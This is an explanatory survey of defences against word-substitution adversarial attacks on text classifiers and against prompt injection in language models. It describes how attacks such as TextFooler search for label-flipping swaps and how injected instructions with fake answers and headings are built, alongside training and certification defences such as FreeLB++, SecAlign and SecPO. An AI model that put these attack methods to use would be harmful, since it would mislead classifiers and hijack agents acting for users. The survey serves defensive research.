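# Why defences built on known attacks can fail: retraining cost, narrow coverage and assumptions about the attacker

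## What a defence can know about its attacker

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while a person still reads it the same way. With text, the usual method is a word-substitution attack, in which the attacker swaps words for similar ones until the model's answer changes. Many proposed defences build on attacks the defender already knows. Some train the model on examples of a known attack, and others assume that the defender knows which list of synonyms the attacker will use. Other defences leave the model unchanged and process the incoming text instead. The choice between these approaches depends partly on cost and partly on how much a defender can know about a future attacker.

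The early work concerned text classifiers, programs that sort writing into fixed categories such as positive or negative reviews, spam or ordinary mail, and toxic or harmless comments. These included commercial products as well as research models. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) tested an attack on the sentiment-analysis services of Amazon and Microsoft and reached a 100% success rate on film reviews.

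### Two words in a film review

A classifier built on BERT, a 2018 language model that many such systems used as their base, labelled the sentence "This film offers many delights and surprises" positive. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) replaced "film" with "movie" and "many" with "enough", and the label changed to negative, even though the new sentence is still positive, with only slightly fainter praise.

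The classifier turns the text into numbers, computes a score for each possible label, and outputs the label with the highest score. Most of the attacks discussed here need only those scores. The attacker cannot see the model's weights or training data, but can submit texts and look at what comes back, the same access that any customer of an online service has. Researchers call this the black-box setting.

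Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced an attack named TextFooler, whose search is typical. The attacker begins by ranking the words. Delete one word, submit the rest, and note how far the score for the correct label falls:

importance of a word = score of the full text − score of the text without that word

If deleting a word flips the label, the word's importance score also includes the rise in the wrong label's score. The attacker leaves words such as "the" and "when" out of the ranking because replacing them tends to break the grammar. The attacker then takes the most important word, collects up to 50 candidate replacements, and discards those that are the wrong part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much. Next, the attacker submits the text with each remaining candidate in turn. If any of them flip the label, the attacker keeps the one of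 those closest in meaning to the original and stops. If none do, the attacker keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word.

This search is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders an earlier swap, but it still works well. On film reviews of about 20 words, TextFooler cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, changing 16.7% of the words and submitting 166 texts per review on average. On reviews averaging 215 words, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, with only 6.1% of the words changed but 1,134 texts submitted per review. Much of the drop depends on the ranking. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy on the short reviews fell only to 68.3%.

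The evidence is mixed on whether people still read the altered text the same way. In Jin and colleagues' test, human judges gave the original and altered versions of short film reviews the same label 92% of the time. Garg and Ramakrishnan compared TextFooler with their own word-replacement attack on three datasets. Their annotators named the right sentiment for 90% to 96% of the original texts, but for only 79% to 83% of those altered by TextFooler and 84% to 85% of those altered by the other attack. Some attacks counted as successful therefore changed the meaning of the text, and a defence should not be blamed for those.

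### Limits on the attacker

An attacker who may replace every word can simply write a different review. Any test of a defence therefore has to say what the attacker may do. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, set four limits when they compared eleven defences under common conditions:

- The altered text must score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original. The score comes from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare them.
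- The attacker may consider at most 50 substitutes for any one word.
- The attacker may change at most 30% of the words in a short news item, or 10% of those in a film review.
- The number of queries, meaning texts submitted to the model, may not exceed 50 times the length of the text in words. For a review of 208 words, the average in their data, that allows 10,400.

The query limit matters because some attacks need far more queries than others. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) report in *BERT-ATTACK* that an older attack, which generates candidate texts with a genetic algorithm, averages 6,493 queries per film review, nearly six times TextFooler's figure. A service can make such an attack expensive by charging for each query, or hinder it by blocking customers who send thousands of near-identical texts.

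Limits like these make it possible to compare defences, but a defender can rely on them only in a benchmark, because a real spammer has no reason to stop at changing 10% of the words.

### Where the substitute words come from

A word's substitution set is the set of words that an attacker may replace it with. Many papers call this the synonym set, though plenty of its members are not synonyms.

Attackers often find replacement words in a word embedding, a table that gives each word a list of numbers so that related words lie close together. The attacker looks up a word and takes its nearest neighbours. GloVe, a widely used embedding, derives its numbers from which words occur near one another in large collections of text. Opposites tend to occur in similar contexts, so they can also lie close together. In *TextBugger*, Li and colleagues noticed that word2vec, another embedding built from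 patterns of use, can put "better" right next to "worst". Swapping one for the other would reverse the meaning of a review.

Counter-fitting addresses this problem. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) used 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs to adjust existing embeddings, including GloVe. The adjustment pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart, as *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) describes it. Antonyms from a single dictionary were enough to raise GloVe's score from 0.41 to 0.52 on SimLex-999, a test of how well an embedding captures similarity of meaning. TextFooler takes its 50 candidates from a counter-fitted embedding.

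An attacker can also choose replacement words from a dictionary instead of using embeddings. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack called PWWS, which takes synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database of English, and can also replace a name with another of the same type, such as one place name with another. In one example, changing only "funny" to "laughable" switched a review's predicted label from positive, with 96.7% confidence, to negative, with 74.8% confidence.

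Replacement words drawn from embeddings or dictionaries don't depend on the rest of the sentence, which is a weakness for the attacker. For example, an embedding may give "broke" as a replacement for "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor". Masked language models, of which BERT is the standard example, avoid this because they are trained to fill in hidden words, so their candidates fit the surrounding text. These candidates can still change the meaning. In "the food was good", BERT may well replace "good" with "bad". The BAE attack hides the word, collects BERT's suggestions, and relies on a sentence-similarity filter to remove the worst of them. BERT-Attack leaves the original word in place while BERT generates candidates, which keeps them closer to that word, and it also filters out antonyms for sentiment tasks.

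The last source is misspelling. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepWordBug, an attack that swaps, replaces, deletes or inserts single characters. A classifier with a fixed vocabulary has no entry for "Artsit", so it treats the word as unknown and loses whatever "Artist" contributed to the score. People overlook the error, but a spelling checker may catch it, which Ren and colleagues gave as a reason for using only real words.

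These sources differ in whether a defender can list the possible substitutions in advance. A defender with the same embedding or dictionary as the attacker can write out the whole set, word by word. No such list exists for a masked language model, because its candidates for a word like "many" change with the sentence, and no one can usefully list every misspelling. Even attacks that both swap whole words can produce quite different texts. In the seven-word review that opened this discussion, TextFooler replaced "film" with "flick" and "many" with "disparate", while BAE used "movie" and "enough". Training a model on one version does not obviously prepare it for the other.

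An attack's name does not fully determine where its words come from, either. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) put published attacks into a common software framework, and most later comparisons of defences use its versions, which do not always match the original papers.

| Attack | Source of substitutes in the original paper | Differences to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding | The paper gives a minimum word similarity of 0.7; the released code uses 0.5, according to TextAttack |
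| PWWS | WordNet synonyms, plus names of the same type | TextAttack's catalogue lists WordNet only |
| TextBugger | Five nearest neighbours in GloVe, plus misspellings | The catalogue lists the misspellings only |
| BERT-Attack | BERT, with the original word left in place | The catalogue lists masked prediction |
| BAE | BERT, with the original word hidden | Three of the paper's four versions can also insert words |
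| DeepWordBug | Misspellings | The catalogue lists the same four edits |

The similarity limit of 0.84 comes from a correction to TextFooler's released code, which measures the angle between two sentences but omits a division by π. TextAttack restores the division, which turns the original threshold of 0.5 into 1 − 0.5/π, or about 0.84. Papers also differ in how they describe the same attack. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, list PWWS as an attack that uses counter-fitted embeddings, although its own paper uses WordNet. In the 2021 benchmark, Li and colleagues chose their limits using attacks that relied on GloVe neighbours, then ran the main tests with counter-fitted ones.

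Details like these can change results considerably. TextAttack's documentation advises against directly comparing its ready-made attacks, because a higher success rate may only reflect looser limits.

### How to score a defence

Four measures recur in the experiments, and the 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues uses all of them. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the model answers correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still answers correctly after an attacker has tried to change the answer. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal. The average number of queries indicates how much effort the attacker needed.

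For example, an undefended BERT classifier of news topics had a clean accuracy of 94.5%. Under attack by TextFooler, its accuracy fell to 19.1%, with an attack success rate of 79.6% and 317 queries per text. The success rate and the accuracy under attack do not add up to 100% because the success rate excludes texts that the model already gets wrong, which need no attack.

That small gap causes confusion. Gupta and colleagues report a figure called "adversarial accuracy", which they define as 100% minus the attack success rate. For the news classifier it would be 20.4% rather than 19.1%, which hardly matters. But if a defence damages the model so badly that it gets only half of ordinary texts right, and attacks succeed on 60% of those, the model's accuracy under attack is 20% while its "adversarial accuracy" is 40%. The figure most overstates accuracy under attack for the defences that do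 the most harm to ordinary use, so it should be reported with the clean accuracy.

### The same problem with language models

The main concern has shifted from film reviews to general-purpose language models, which answer questions, read documents and act on a user's behalf. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page, and meant to redirect it from the user's task. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Unlike the older attacks, neither has to stay close to an original text, so similarity limits have little purpose and the defender has no substitution set to list, even in principle. The attack success rate applies unchanged, but the share of ordinary tasks the system still completes replaces clean accuracy. As before, developers can either train the model on attacks they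 have seen or leave it unchanged and put a safeguard between it and the attacker.

### Two questions about any defence

Whether a defence needs to know the attack is a separate question from whether it needs to retrain the model. Adversarial data augmentation, the most familiar defence, needs both. It runs a known attack on the training data, adds the results with their correct labels, and trains the model on the enlarged set. Other defences need only the first, only the second, or neither.

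| | Retrains the protected model | Leaves the protected model unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs to know the attack** | Adversarial data augmentation | ATINTER, a separate rewriter that learns from TextFooler's output to restore the original text |
| **Does not need to know the attack** | RanMASK, which trains the model on texts with randomly chosen words hidden | A general-purpose language model with a prompt to clean up the text before the classifier receives it |

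A defence can avoid retraining the classifier and still depend on assumptions about the attacker. ATINTER, built by Gupta and colleagues, leaves the classifier unchanged, but the rewriter in front of it has learned from one attack, and whether it can undo others has to be tested. RanMASK does require training, but it assumes nothing about the attacker's word list. Li and colleagues classify twelve defences by whether they rely on a synonym set fixed in advance, and find that seven do and five do not. Four of those five are forms of adversarial training, in which each training step first searches for a harmful change to the input and then teaches the model to withstand it. These four make the change to the numbers in the embedding, so they need no list of replacement words.

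The table's columns separate defences fairly cleanly by whether the model's weights change, but its rows are a matter of degree. A defender may know the attacker's exact algorithm, only the source of the substitute words, or only that someone will swap words. Even the language model in the bottom right cell needs a prompt, and whoever writes it has some idea of what an attack looks like. A prompt to correct odd word choices may do nothing about a hidden instruction in perfect English.

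## The case for training on attacks

A classifier that changes its answer when "film" becomes "movie" has learned something wrong about English. Supporters of training want to correct that error in the model's weights instead of filtering out bad inputs. The trained model makes no extra passes over the text, so it answers as quickly as the undefended version, and there is no separate filter for an attacker to get around. Li and colleagues also concluded from their 2021 benchmark, the main comparison of defences for text classifiers, that adversarial training was still the most effective defence.

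### Adding attacked texts to the training set

Adversarial data augmentation is the simplest way to train on attacks. The defender attacks a trained classifier, then retrains it with the altered texts added under their original labels. A classifier trained on the same review with "film" and with "flick", labelled positive both times, is less likely to rely on either word.

Training on attacks works fairly well on short texts and has almost no effect on accuracy in ordinary use. Li and colleagues tested it on AG News, a collection of news items in four categories. Adding attack examples to the training data roughly doubled a BERT classifier's accuracy under the TextFooler attack, to 38.6%, while accuracy on unaltered text fell by a tenth of a percentage point.

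The main weakness is narrow coverage. The average AG News item has 44 words. If an attacker may change 13 of them and has 50 substitutes for each, the item has about 6 × 10³² possible altered versions. A similarity check would rule out most of these, but the training set can still hold only a tiny sample of the rest. A variant called MixADA blends pairs of training examples into intermediate ones to widen coverage. On AG News it did slightly worse than plain augmentation under TextFooler, at 37.5%, and also did worse under the benchmark's other two attacks.

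The added examples also go stale. They fooled the classifier as it was before retraining, whereas a real attacker searches for the weak points of the retrained one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, argued that robust training needs plenty of examples generated against the model's current weights, and that existing attacks were too slow to supply them. Instead of submitting a text for every candidate word, as TextFooler does, their faster attack estimates the effect of each swap from the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the numbers raises the model's error fastest:

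estimated harm of a swap = (embedding of the substitute − embedding of the original word) · gradient of the loss

The dot product multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every word, so the attacker can compare all the candidates at once. Wang and colleagues report that the attack is about 20 times as fast as the fastest earlier one. That speed made it practical to attack each training text again as the weights changed. Their training loss gives equal weight to errors on the original and the attacked text, and adds a penalty when the model scores the two differently.

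This fixes the staleness, but the defender must still choose a set of allowed substitutions for each word. Wang and colleagues used all the words within a fixed distance of the original word in a counter-fitted embedding.

### Searching among numbers instead of words

Since a classifier works on the numbers in its embedding and not on the words themselves, a defender can skip the substitute words and alter the numbers directly. Let X be the numbers for one text, y its correct label and δ a change to the numbers. Adversarial training then has the following objective:

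minimise over θ the average, across training texts, of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

θ stands for the model's weights, f_θ for the model with those weights, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct label. The size of the change, ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squares of its entries, and ε is the largest size allowed. The inner maximum is the loss under the most harmful change within that limit. The outer minimum is the lowest value this loss can reach by changing the weights. Researchers call this a min-max objective.

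No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network, so training approximates it in steps:

1. Start with a small change δ, often a random one.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ.
3. Move δ a fixed distance α in that direction.
4. If δ is now larger than ε, shrink it back to size ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the weights so that the model does better on the altered numbers.

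Steps 2 to 4 make up a single formula, in which g is the gradient and Π, called the projection, does the shrinking:

δ_{t+1} = Π( δ_t + α · g(δ_t) / ‖g(δ_t)‖ )

Dividing the gradient by its size gives every step the same length. The procedure is called projected gradient descent (PGD), even though these steps move in the direction that increases the loss.

The defender computes the harmful changes from the model's own gradients, so they don't need TextFooler or any other named attack and never have to produce an altered sentence. This is the strongest answer to the complaint that training prepares a model only for the attacks its developers already had.

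Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, went further and called an attacker who alters embeddings "strictly stronger" than one who alters text, because altered embeddings can reach points that correspond to no word. That is true only within the bound ε, which limits how far training moves an embedding. If replacing "film" with "flick" changes the embedding by more than ε, training never covers the change that a real attacker would make.

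Zhu and colleagues used adversarial training to improve accuracy rather than security. In image recognition, it had lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by as much as 10% on one standard dataset and 15% on another. But their method for language models, FreeLB, raised BERT's score on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4.

FreeLB also uses the weight gradients that ordinary PGD training discards at the intermediate steps of the search. Each step already requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the same backward pass can yield these gradients with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages them over all K steps and then updates the weights once, as if it had trained on a batch K times larger. The search still multiplies the computation needed for training.

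### Removing the bound

Li and colleagues suspected that the small bound was making these methods less effective. They removed the projection from FreeLB and ran the search for longer, with 30 steps on AG News and 10 on film reviews, and named the result FreeLB++. The number of steps now limits the change to the embedding, as ε did before, because each step has length α and t steps can move δ at most t × α from its starting point.

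In a separate experiment on AG News, raising the bound ε from 0.01 to 0.1 lifted FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler from 30.5% to 36.1%, and raising it to 1 gave 45.8%. Removing the bound gave the same result, because a bound of 1 was already too loose to constrain the search. Accuracy with plain PGD training rose even more, from 21.8% to 45.2%.

More steps helped up to a point. FreeLB++ reached its best clean accuracy at 5 steps and its best accuracy under attack at 30. Li and colleagues suggest that past that point the altered inputs no longer resemble the originals, so learning from them makes the model worse.

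The size of the improvement over FreeLB may depend on the settings used for FreeLB. The benchmark paper describes 0.01 as a typical bound, citing Zhu and colleagues. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which still uses FreeLB as a baseline and reports following its original settings, lists bounds between 0.15 and 0.6. If those are the original settings, the benchmark may have given FreeLB a much tighter bound than its inventors did, and part of the gain from FreeLB++ may come from undoing that. The training needed no named attack, but the choice of 30 steps probably benefited from the three attacks that the benchmark used for grading, since accuracy under those attacks peaked at 30 steps.

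### The 2021 benchmark

Earlier papers had each tested defences against a few attacks under their own limits, which made the results hard to compare. Li and colleagues held every attack to the same four limits. They capped the set of substitutes at 50 because larger sets barely lowered accuracy further. From five candidate attacks, they chose three that had performed well: TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack. Every defence protected a BERT classifier, and they measured accuracy under attack on 1,000 randomly chosen test texts from each dataset. They also did not let the defenders see the attackers' synonym sets, which weakened the defences built on such sets.

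The table gives the main results as percentages of texts classified correctly. IMDB is a collection of film reviews. SAFER and RanMASK combine the classifier's outputs on many randomly altered copies of a text.

| Defence | AG News, clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
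| Augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

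FreeLB++ has the best score in five of the six attack columns. It also improves clean accuracy on both datasets, whereas security measures normally reduce performance in ordinary use. RanMASK, for example, lowers clean accuracy on AG News by almost three points.

The exception is BERT-Attack on AG News, where FreeLB++ does worse than RanMASK, ordinary FreeLB and even augmentation. Loosening the bound did not help there. In the experiment that varied ε, FreeLB's accuracy under BERT-Attack was 43.6% with the tightest bound and 42.5% with no bound. FreeLB++'s lead over SAFER under BERT-Attack on IMDB is also too small to mean much, because with 1,000 texts, chance alone moves each score by about 1.5 points.

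Attacks still succeeded on between 41% and 57% of the texts they attempted against FreeLB++, the best defence in the benchmark. All eleven defences change how the classifier trains, so the benchmark only compares forms of training with one another. It did not test a rewriter or a filter placed in front of an unchanged model, and therefore cannot show that training works better than either.

### Short texts and long ones

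Augmentation raised accuracy under attack by 16 to 20 percentage points on AG News, but by only 2 to 11 on IMDB. FreeLB++ raised it by 15 to 32 points on AG News and 34 to 38 on IMDB, so its advantage over augmentation was much larger on IMDB's longer texts.

Text length is a plausible explanation. If an attacker can change any 20 of the 208 words in an average IMDB review, with 50 substitutes for each, the review has more than 10⁶¹ altered versions. No defender can add that many examples to the training set, so the added examples cover a far smaller share of possible attacks than they would for a shorter text. Training on embeddings looks for the most harmful direction in which to shift each text's embeddings and corrects the model there, rather than sampling from the altered versions.

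Plain PGD training fits this account. It trails augmentation under all three attacks on AG News and beats it under all three on IMDB, so the pattern doesn't depend on the special tuning of FreeLB++. But the datasets differ in more than length. AG News items are classified by topic and IMDB reviews by opinion, and the attacker may change 30% of the words in a news item but only 10% of those in a review. Cutting the same reviews to different lengths would separate the effect of length from these other differences. The results give a good reason to prefer embedding-based training for long documents, but weaker evidence about why it works better.

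### Teaching a language model which instructions to follow

A family of defences against prompt injection now uses the same idea. These defences treat the answer the model would have given without the injected instruction as the correct one, because a language model has no short list of labels from which to take it. Developers can collect such answers automatically.

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, traced the problem to applications that send a model its instructions and its data as a single string of text. Databases once had the same flaw, and engineers fixed it by passing commands and data separately. StruQ has a front end that puts the trusted instruction and the untrusted data in separate sections, divided by reserved markers, and deletes any copies of those markers from the data. The developers then train a model to follow instructions only in the trusted section. Their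 training set has three parts:

- Half of the examples are ordinary ones, to preserve the model's general ability.
- In a quarter, the data section ends with a second instruction taken at random from elsewhere in the dataset.
- In the last quarter, the data section also contains a fake answer to the original task and fake section headings, so that the second instruction looks like the start of a new request.

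In training, the target response always answers only the trusted instruction. On two models with about seven billion parameters, Llama and Mistral, StruQ cut the success rate of hand-written attacks from as high as 96% to 2% or less. On ordinary tasks, Llama's win rate against a reference model stayed level, and Mistral's fell from 80.0% to 78.7%. Attacks whose wording was optimised against the model still succeeded far more often than hand-written ones.

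The next version added a bad answer for the model to avoid. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *SecAlign* that a classifier chooses among a few labels, so raising the probability of the right one almost automatically lowers the others. A language model with a vocabulary of V tokens (words and word pieces) has V^L possible answers that are L tokens long, so making one of them more likely does little to suppress any particular bad one.

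Each SecAlign training example has an input and two responses. In one example, the trusted instruction asks for a Python function, and the data section says the task is to check whether a number is prime, followed by an unrelated question about whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred response is the function, and the rejected response states that dinosaurs are extinct. No one has to write or label anything by hand, because the dataset already contains both responses as answers to the two requests.

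SecAlign trains on these examples with direct preference optimisation, or DPO, a method that developers also use to fit models to human preferences:

loss = −log σ( β · log[ π(good) / π₀(good) ] − β · log[ π(bad) / π₀(bad) ] )

π(good) is the probability that the model in training gives the preferred response to the injected input, and π₀(good) is the same probability for the model before this training. The terms for the rejected response are defined the same way. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that scales the comparison. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, and the comparison with the starting model discourages the trained model from differing too much from it.

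Chen and colleagues reported that none of their hand-written attacks succeeded against five models trained with SecAlign. Against attacks with optimised wording, the highest success rate on Llama3-8B-Instruct was 8%, compared with 45% for StruQ. The test was narrow, with 208 tasks and an injected instruction that was usually just to print a particular word. SecAlign resembles adversarial training, but it prepares its attacked inputs before training starts, so in that respect it is closer to augmentation than to FreeLB. Its developers made this simplification because the available search methods were too slow.

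### What a model may learn instead

A defence trained on attacks can pick up an accidental feature of the examples. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found this in *Meta-SecAlign* when they applied SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email and banking on a user's behalf. The undefended model completed 59.8% of the benchmark's ordinary tasks, and the SecAlign version completed 6.2%.

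SecAlign always placed the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model could succeed in training by ignoring whatever instruction came last. In an agent, the last instruction often comes from the user, so the model ignored it and returned nothing. Meta-SecAlign puts the injection at the beginning of the data in 45% of examples and at the end in another 45%. The remaining 10% use a fake completed answer, as in StruQ.

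Meta-SecAlign also changed the source of the training responses. SecAlign used responses from an old dataset, written by an earlier model, and training on them pulled the new model towards the earlier model's style. In Meta-SecAlign, the starting model writes both responses itself, one to the clean request and one to the injected instruction alone.

With both changes, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed 84.5% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, and the attack success rate fell from 14.7% without a defence to 1.9%. The defended model completed more ordinary tasks than the undefended one, but this gain seems peculiar to that Llama model. The result for Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model, is more typical. Its completion rate fell from 89.7% to 87.6% and its attack success rate from 26.7% to 2.2%. Chen and colleagues report that the trained model needs no extra computation when it runs.

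Training of this kind depends on the surrounding software to label which text is trusted. If an application mixes a stranger's email into the user's request, the model has no labels to show which text to trust. Where those labels exist, training seems to work well. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that training balances security and usefulness best among four families of defence, although they cite the SecAlign paper itself for that judgement.

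### Searching for attacks during training

The 2026 versions try to improve the training signal. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) addresses responses that answer both the user and the attacker, which DPO cannot sensibly label as either good or bad. The model in training writes a response to an injected input. The starting model then receives the same request without the injection and scores each token of that response by how likely it would have been to produce it. Training encourages the tokens that fit the user's request and discourages those that serve the injection. On AgentDojo's standard attack, the success rate was 4.7%, against 5.5% for Meta-SecAlign in the same tests. The improvement was larger under attacks that adapt to the defence.

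*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) brings back the inner search of the min-max objective. For each training example, one language model proposes eight wordings of the injected instruction in each round. The model in training responds to all of them, and another language model scores how far each response obeys the injection. The best wording goes into the next round. After 30 rounds and 240 attempts, the model trains on the strongest attack found against its current weights. FreeLB has the same structure but searches by following a gradient instead of using a language model to rewrite sentences.

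SecPO also corrects a flaw in the DPO loss. DPO compares the new model with the starting model's behaviour on injected inputs, which is the behaviour the defence is supposed to remove. SecPO instead uses the starting model's behaviour on the clean version of the same input, so the new model can move away from obeying injections while staying close to the original in ordinary use.

The clearest gain under fixed attacks came on DTaP, a benchmark with strong injections in realistic agent tasks. Across 1,838 cases, attacks on Qwen3.6-27B succeeded 50.8% of the time without a defence, 45.9% with Meta-SecAlign and 7.6% with SecPO. With SecPO, the model completed 90.7% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, slightly more than the undefended model, and resisted adaptive attacks far better than it did with Meta-SecAlign.

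These results also complicate the argument for fresh examples. Chen and colleagues ran the full search only while training a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then trained the Qwen model on the saved attacks, with no new search, and it was about as resistant as the Llama model. For prompt injection, then, strong attacks saved from training one model can give another model much of the same benefit, and the older method of augmentation may work much better when the examples are good.

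## The case for guarantees over a known list of word substitutions

Testing a model with attacks can reveal weaknesses but cannot show that none remain. If TextFooler fails to change a review's label, a longer search might still succeed. For this reason, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues warned in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) that training on attacks might create a "false sense of security". They proposed defining every change an attacker may make and proving that none changes the model's answer. Researchers call a defence with such a proof a certified defence.

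Checking every change one by one works only for very short texts. Huang and colleagues give the example "you've seen them a million times", which has 2,951 versions if an attacker may replace up to three letters with those on nearby keys. A computer can check all of those, but not every version of a whole film review. Certified defences instead calculate limits on the model's output that hold for all the versions at once.

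### A box around each word

In the same year, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, applied this idea to whole film reviews. Both teams used interval bound propagation (IBP), a technique from image recognition that tracks the lowest and highest value each number in a network could take. Jia and colleagues' version has four steps:

1. List the allowed substitutes for each word in the text.
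2. Take the embeddings of the word and its substitutes, and note the smallest and largest value in each coordinate. These limits form a box that contains all the embeddings.
3. Calculate, layer by layer, the range of values that each number in the network could take if the inputs were anywhere in their boxes.
4. Compare the final scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no combination of listed substitutes can change the answer.

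Each output of a linear layer is a weighted sum, a · v + b, where v is the input, a is the list of weights and b is a constant. If every input lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, the output lies between c − r and c + r, where:

c = a · (l + u)/2 + b

r = |a| · (u − l)/2

Here |a| is the list of weights with any minus signs removed. A linear layer usually feeds into a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so applying it to the two ends of the input range gives the ends of the output range. Jia and colleagues also derived rules for multiplication and softmax, which networks with memory or attention need.

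Take the word "film" and three substitutes, each with an invented embedding of two numbers. Suppose the classifier has one linear layer, computes 2 × (first number) − (second number) + 2, and labels the text positive if the result is above zero.

| Word | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| film | (2, 1) | 5 |
| movie | (3, 2) | 6 |
| picture | (1, 0) | 4 |
| flick | (3, 3) | 5 |

The first number ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 3, so the centre of the box is (2, 1.5) and its half-widths are 1 and 1.5. The formulas give c = 2 × 2 − 1.5 + 2 = 4.5 and r = 2 × 1 + 1 × 1.5 = 3.5. The score therefore lies between 1 and 8. Even the lowest possible score is above zero, which proves that none of the three substitutes can make the label negative.

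The range is wider than it needs to be. Its lower end comes from the corner (1, 3), where there is no word, and the lowest score of any word is 4. A range this loose can make the proof fail even when no attack exists. If the layer's constant were 0 instead of 2, the four words would score 3, 4, 2 and 3, all still positive, but the proof would fail because the calculated range would run from −1 to 6.

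These boxes allow for an attacker who changes every word at once. Huang and colleagues also wanted proofs against an attacker who may change only a few words, at most δ, and boxes would greatly exaggerate what that attacker could do. They instead take the embeddings of the original text and of every version with one word changed, multiply each version's difference from the original by δ, and draw the smallest convex shape around the resulting points. This shape contains every version with up to δ changes. They pass its corners through the first layer and use ordinary ranges from there on.

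### Training the model to be provable

The ranges for an ordinarily trained network are usually too wide to prove anything. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their networks to keep them narrow, using a combined loss:

loss = (1 − κ) × (loss on the original text) + κ × (highest possible loss within the ranges)

The constant κ sets the balance between the two parts, and its value was 0.8 for film reviews. In the example above, suppose the correct label is positive and the loss is log(1 + e^(−score)), the usual choice for two labels. The original word's score of 5 gives a loss of 0.007, and the lowest possible score of 1 gives 0.313. The combined loss is 0.2 × 0.007 + 0.8 × 0.313, or about 0.25, and nearly all of it comes from the worst case.

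Training can reduce this loss by moving a word and its substitutes closer together, which shrinks the box. To make that possible, Jia and colleagues passed fixed GloVe embeddings through an extra trainable layer and drew the boxes around its outputs. Without the layer, or with the boxes drawn before it, they could certify at most 52.2% of their development reviews. They also began training with small boxes and gradually enlarged them.

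### Results on film reviews

Jia and colleagues based their list on an earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues, which uses a genetic algorithm to search for harmful substitutions. Each word's substitutes are up to eight of its nearest neighbours within a set distance in a counter-fitted embedding. The earlier attack looked up neighbours again after each change, so a word could drift from its original meaning over several steps. Jia and colleagues looked up neighbours only for the words in the original text and allowed each word to be replaced only once.

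They also used a language model to filter out substitutes that made the surrounding text much less likely. They applied this filter only in testing, and trained the network to withstand the full list. The list covered a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and they deleted all other words from the reviews. Otherwise, a network could have been proved robust simply by relying on words that an attacker could not change.

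A simpler defence would give every word and its neighbours the same embedding, so that swapping them has no effect. Jia and colleagues found that chains of neighbours would then merge 19,122 of the 50,000 words into a single group, including both "good" and "bad".

They tested three kinds of network on 1,000 IMDB reviews: one that averages the word embeddings, a convolutional network that processes short runs of words, and an LSTM, which processes the words in order and keeps a memory. For each network, the table shows the percentage of reviews it still classified correctly under the genetic attack and the percentage for which IBP proved that no allowed substitution could cause an error.

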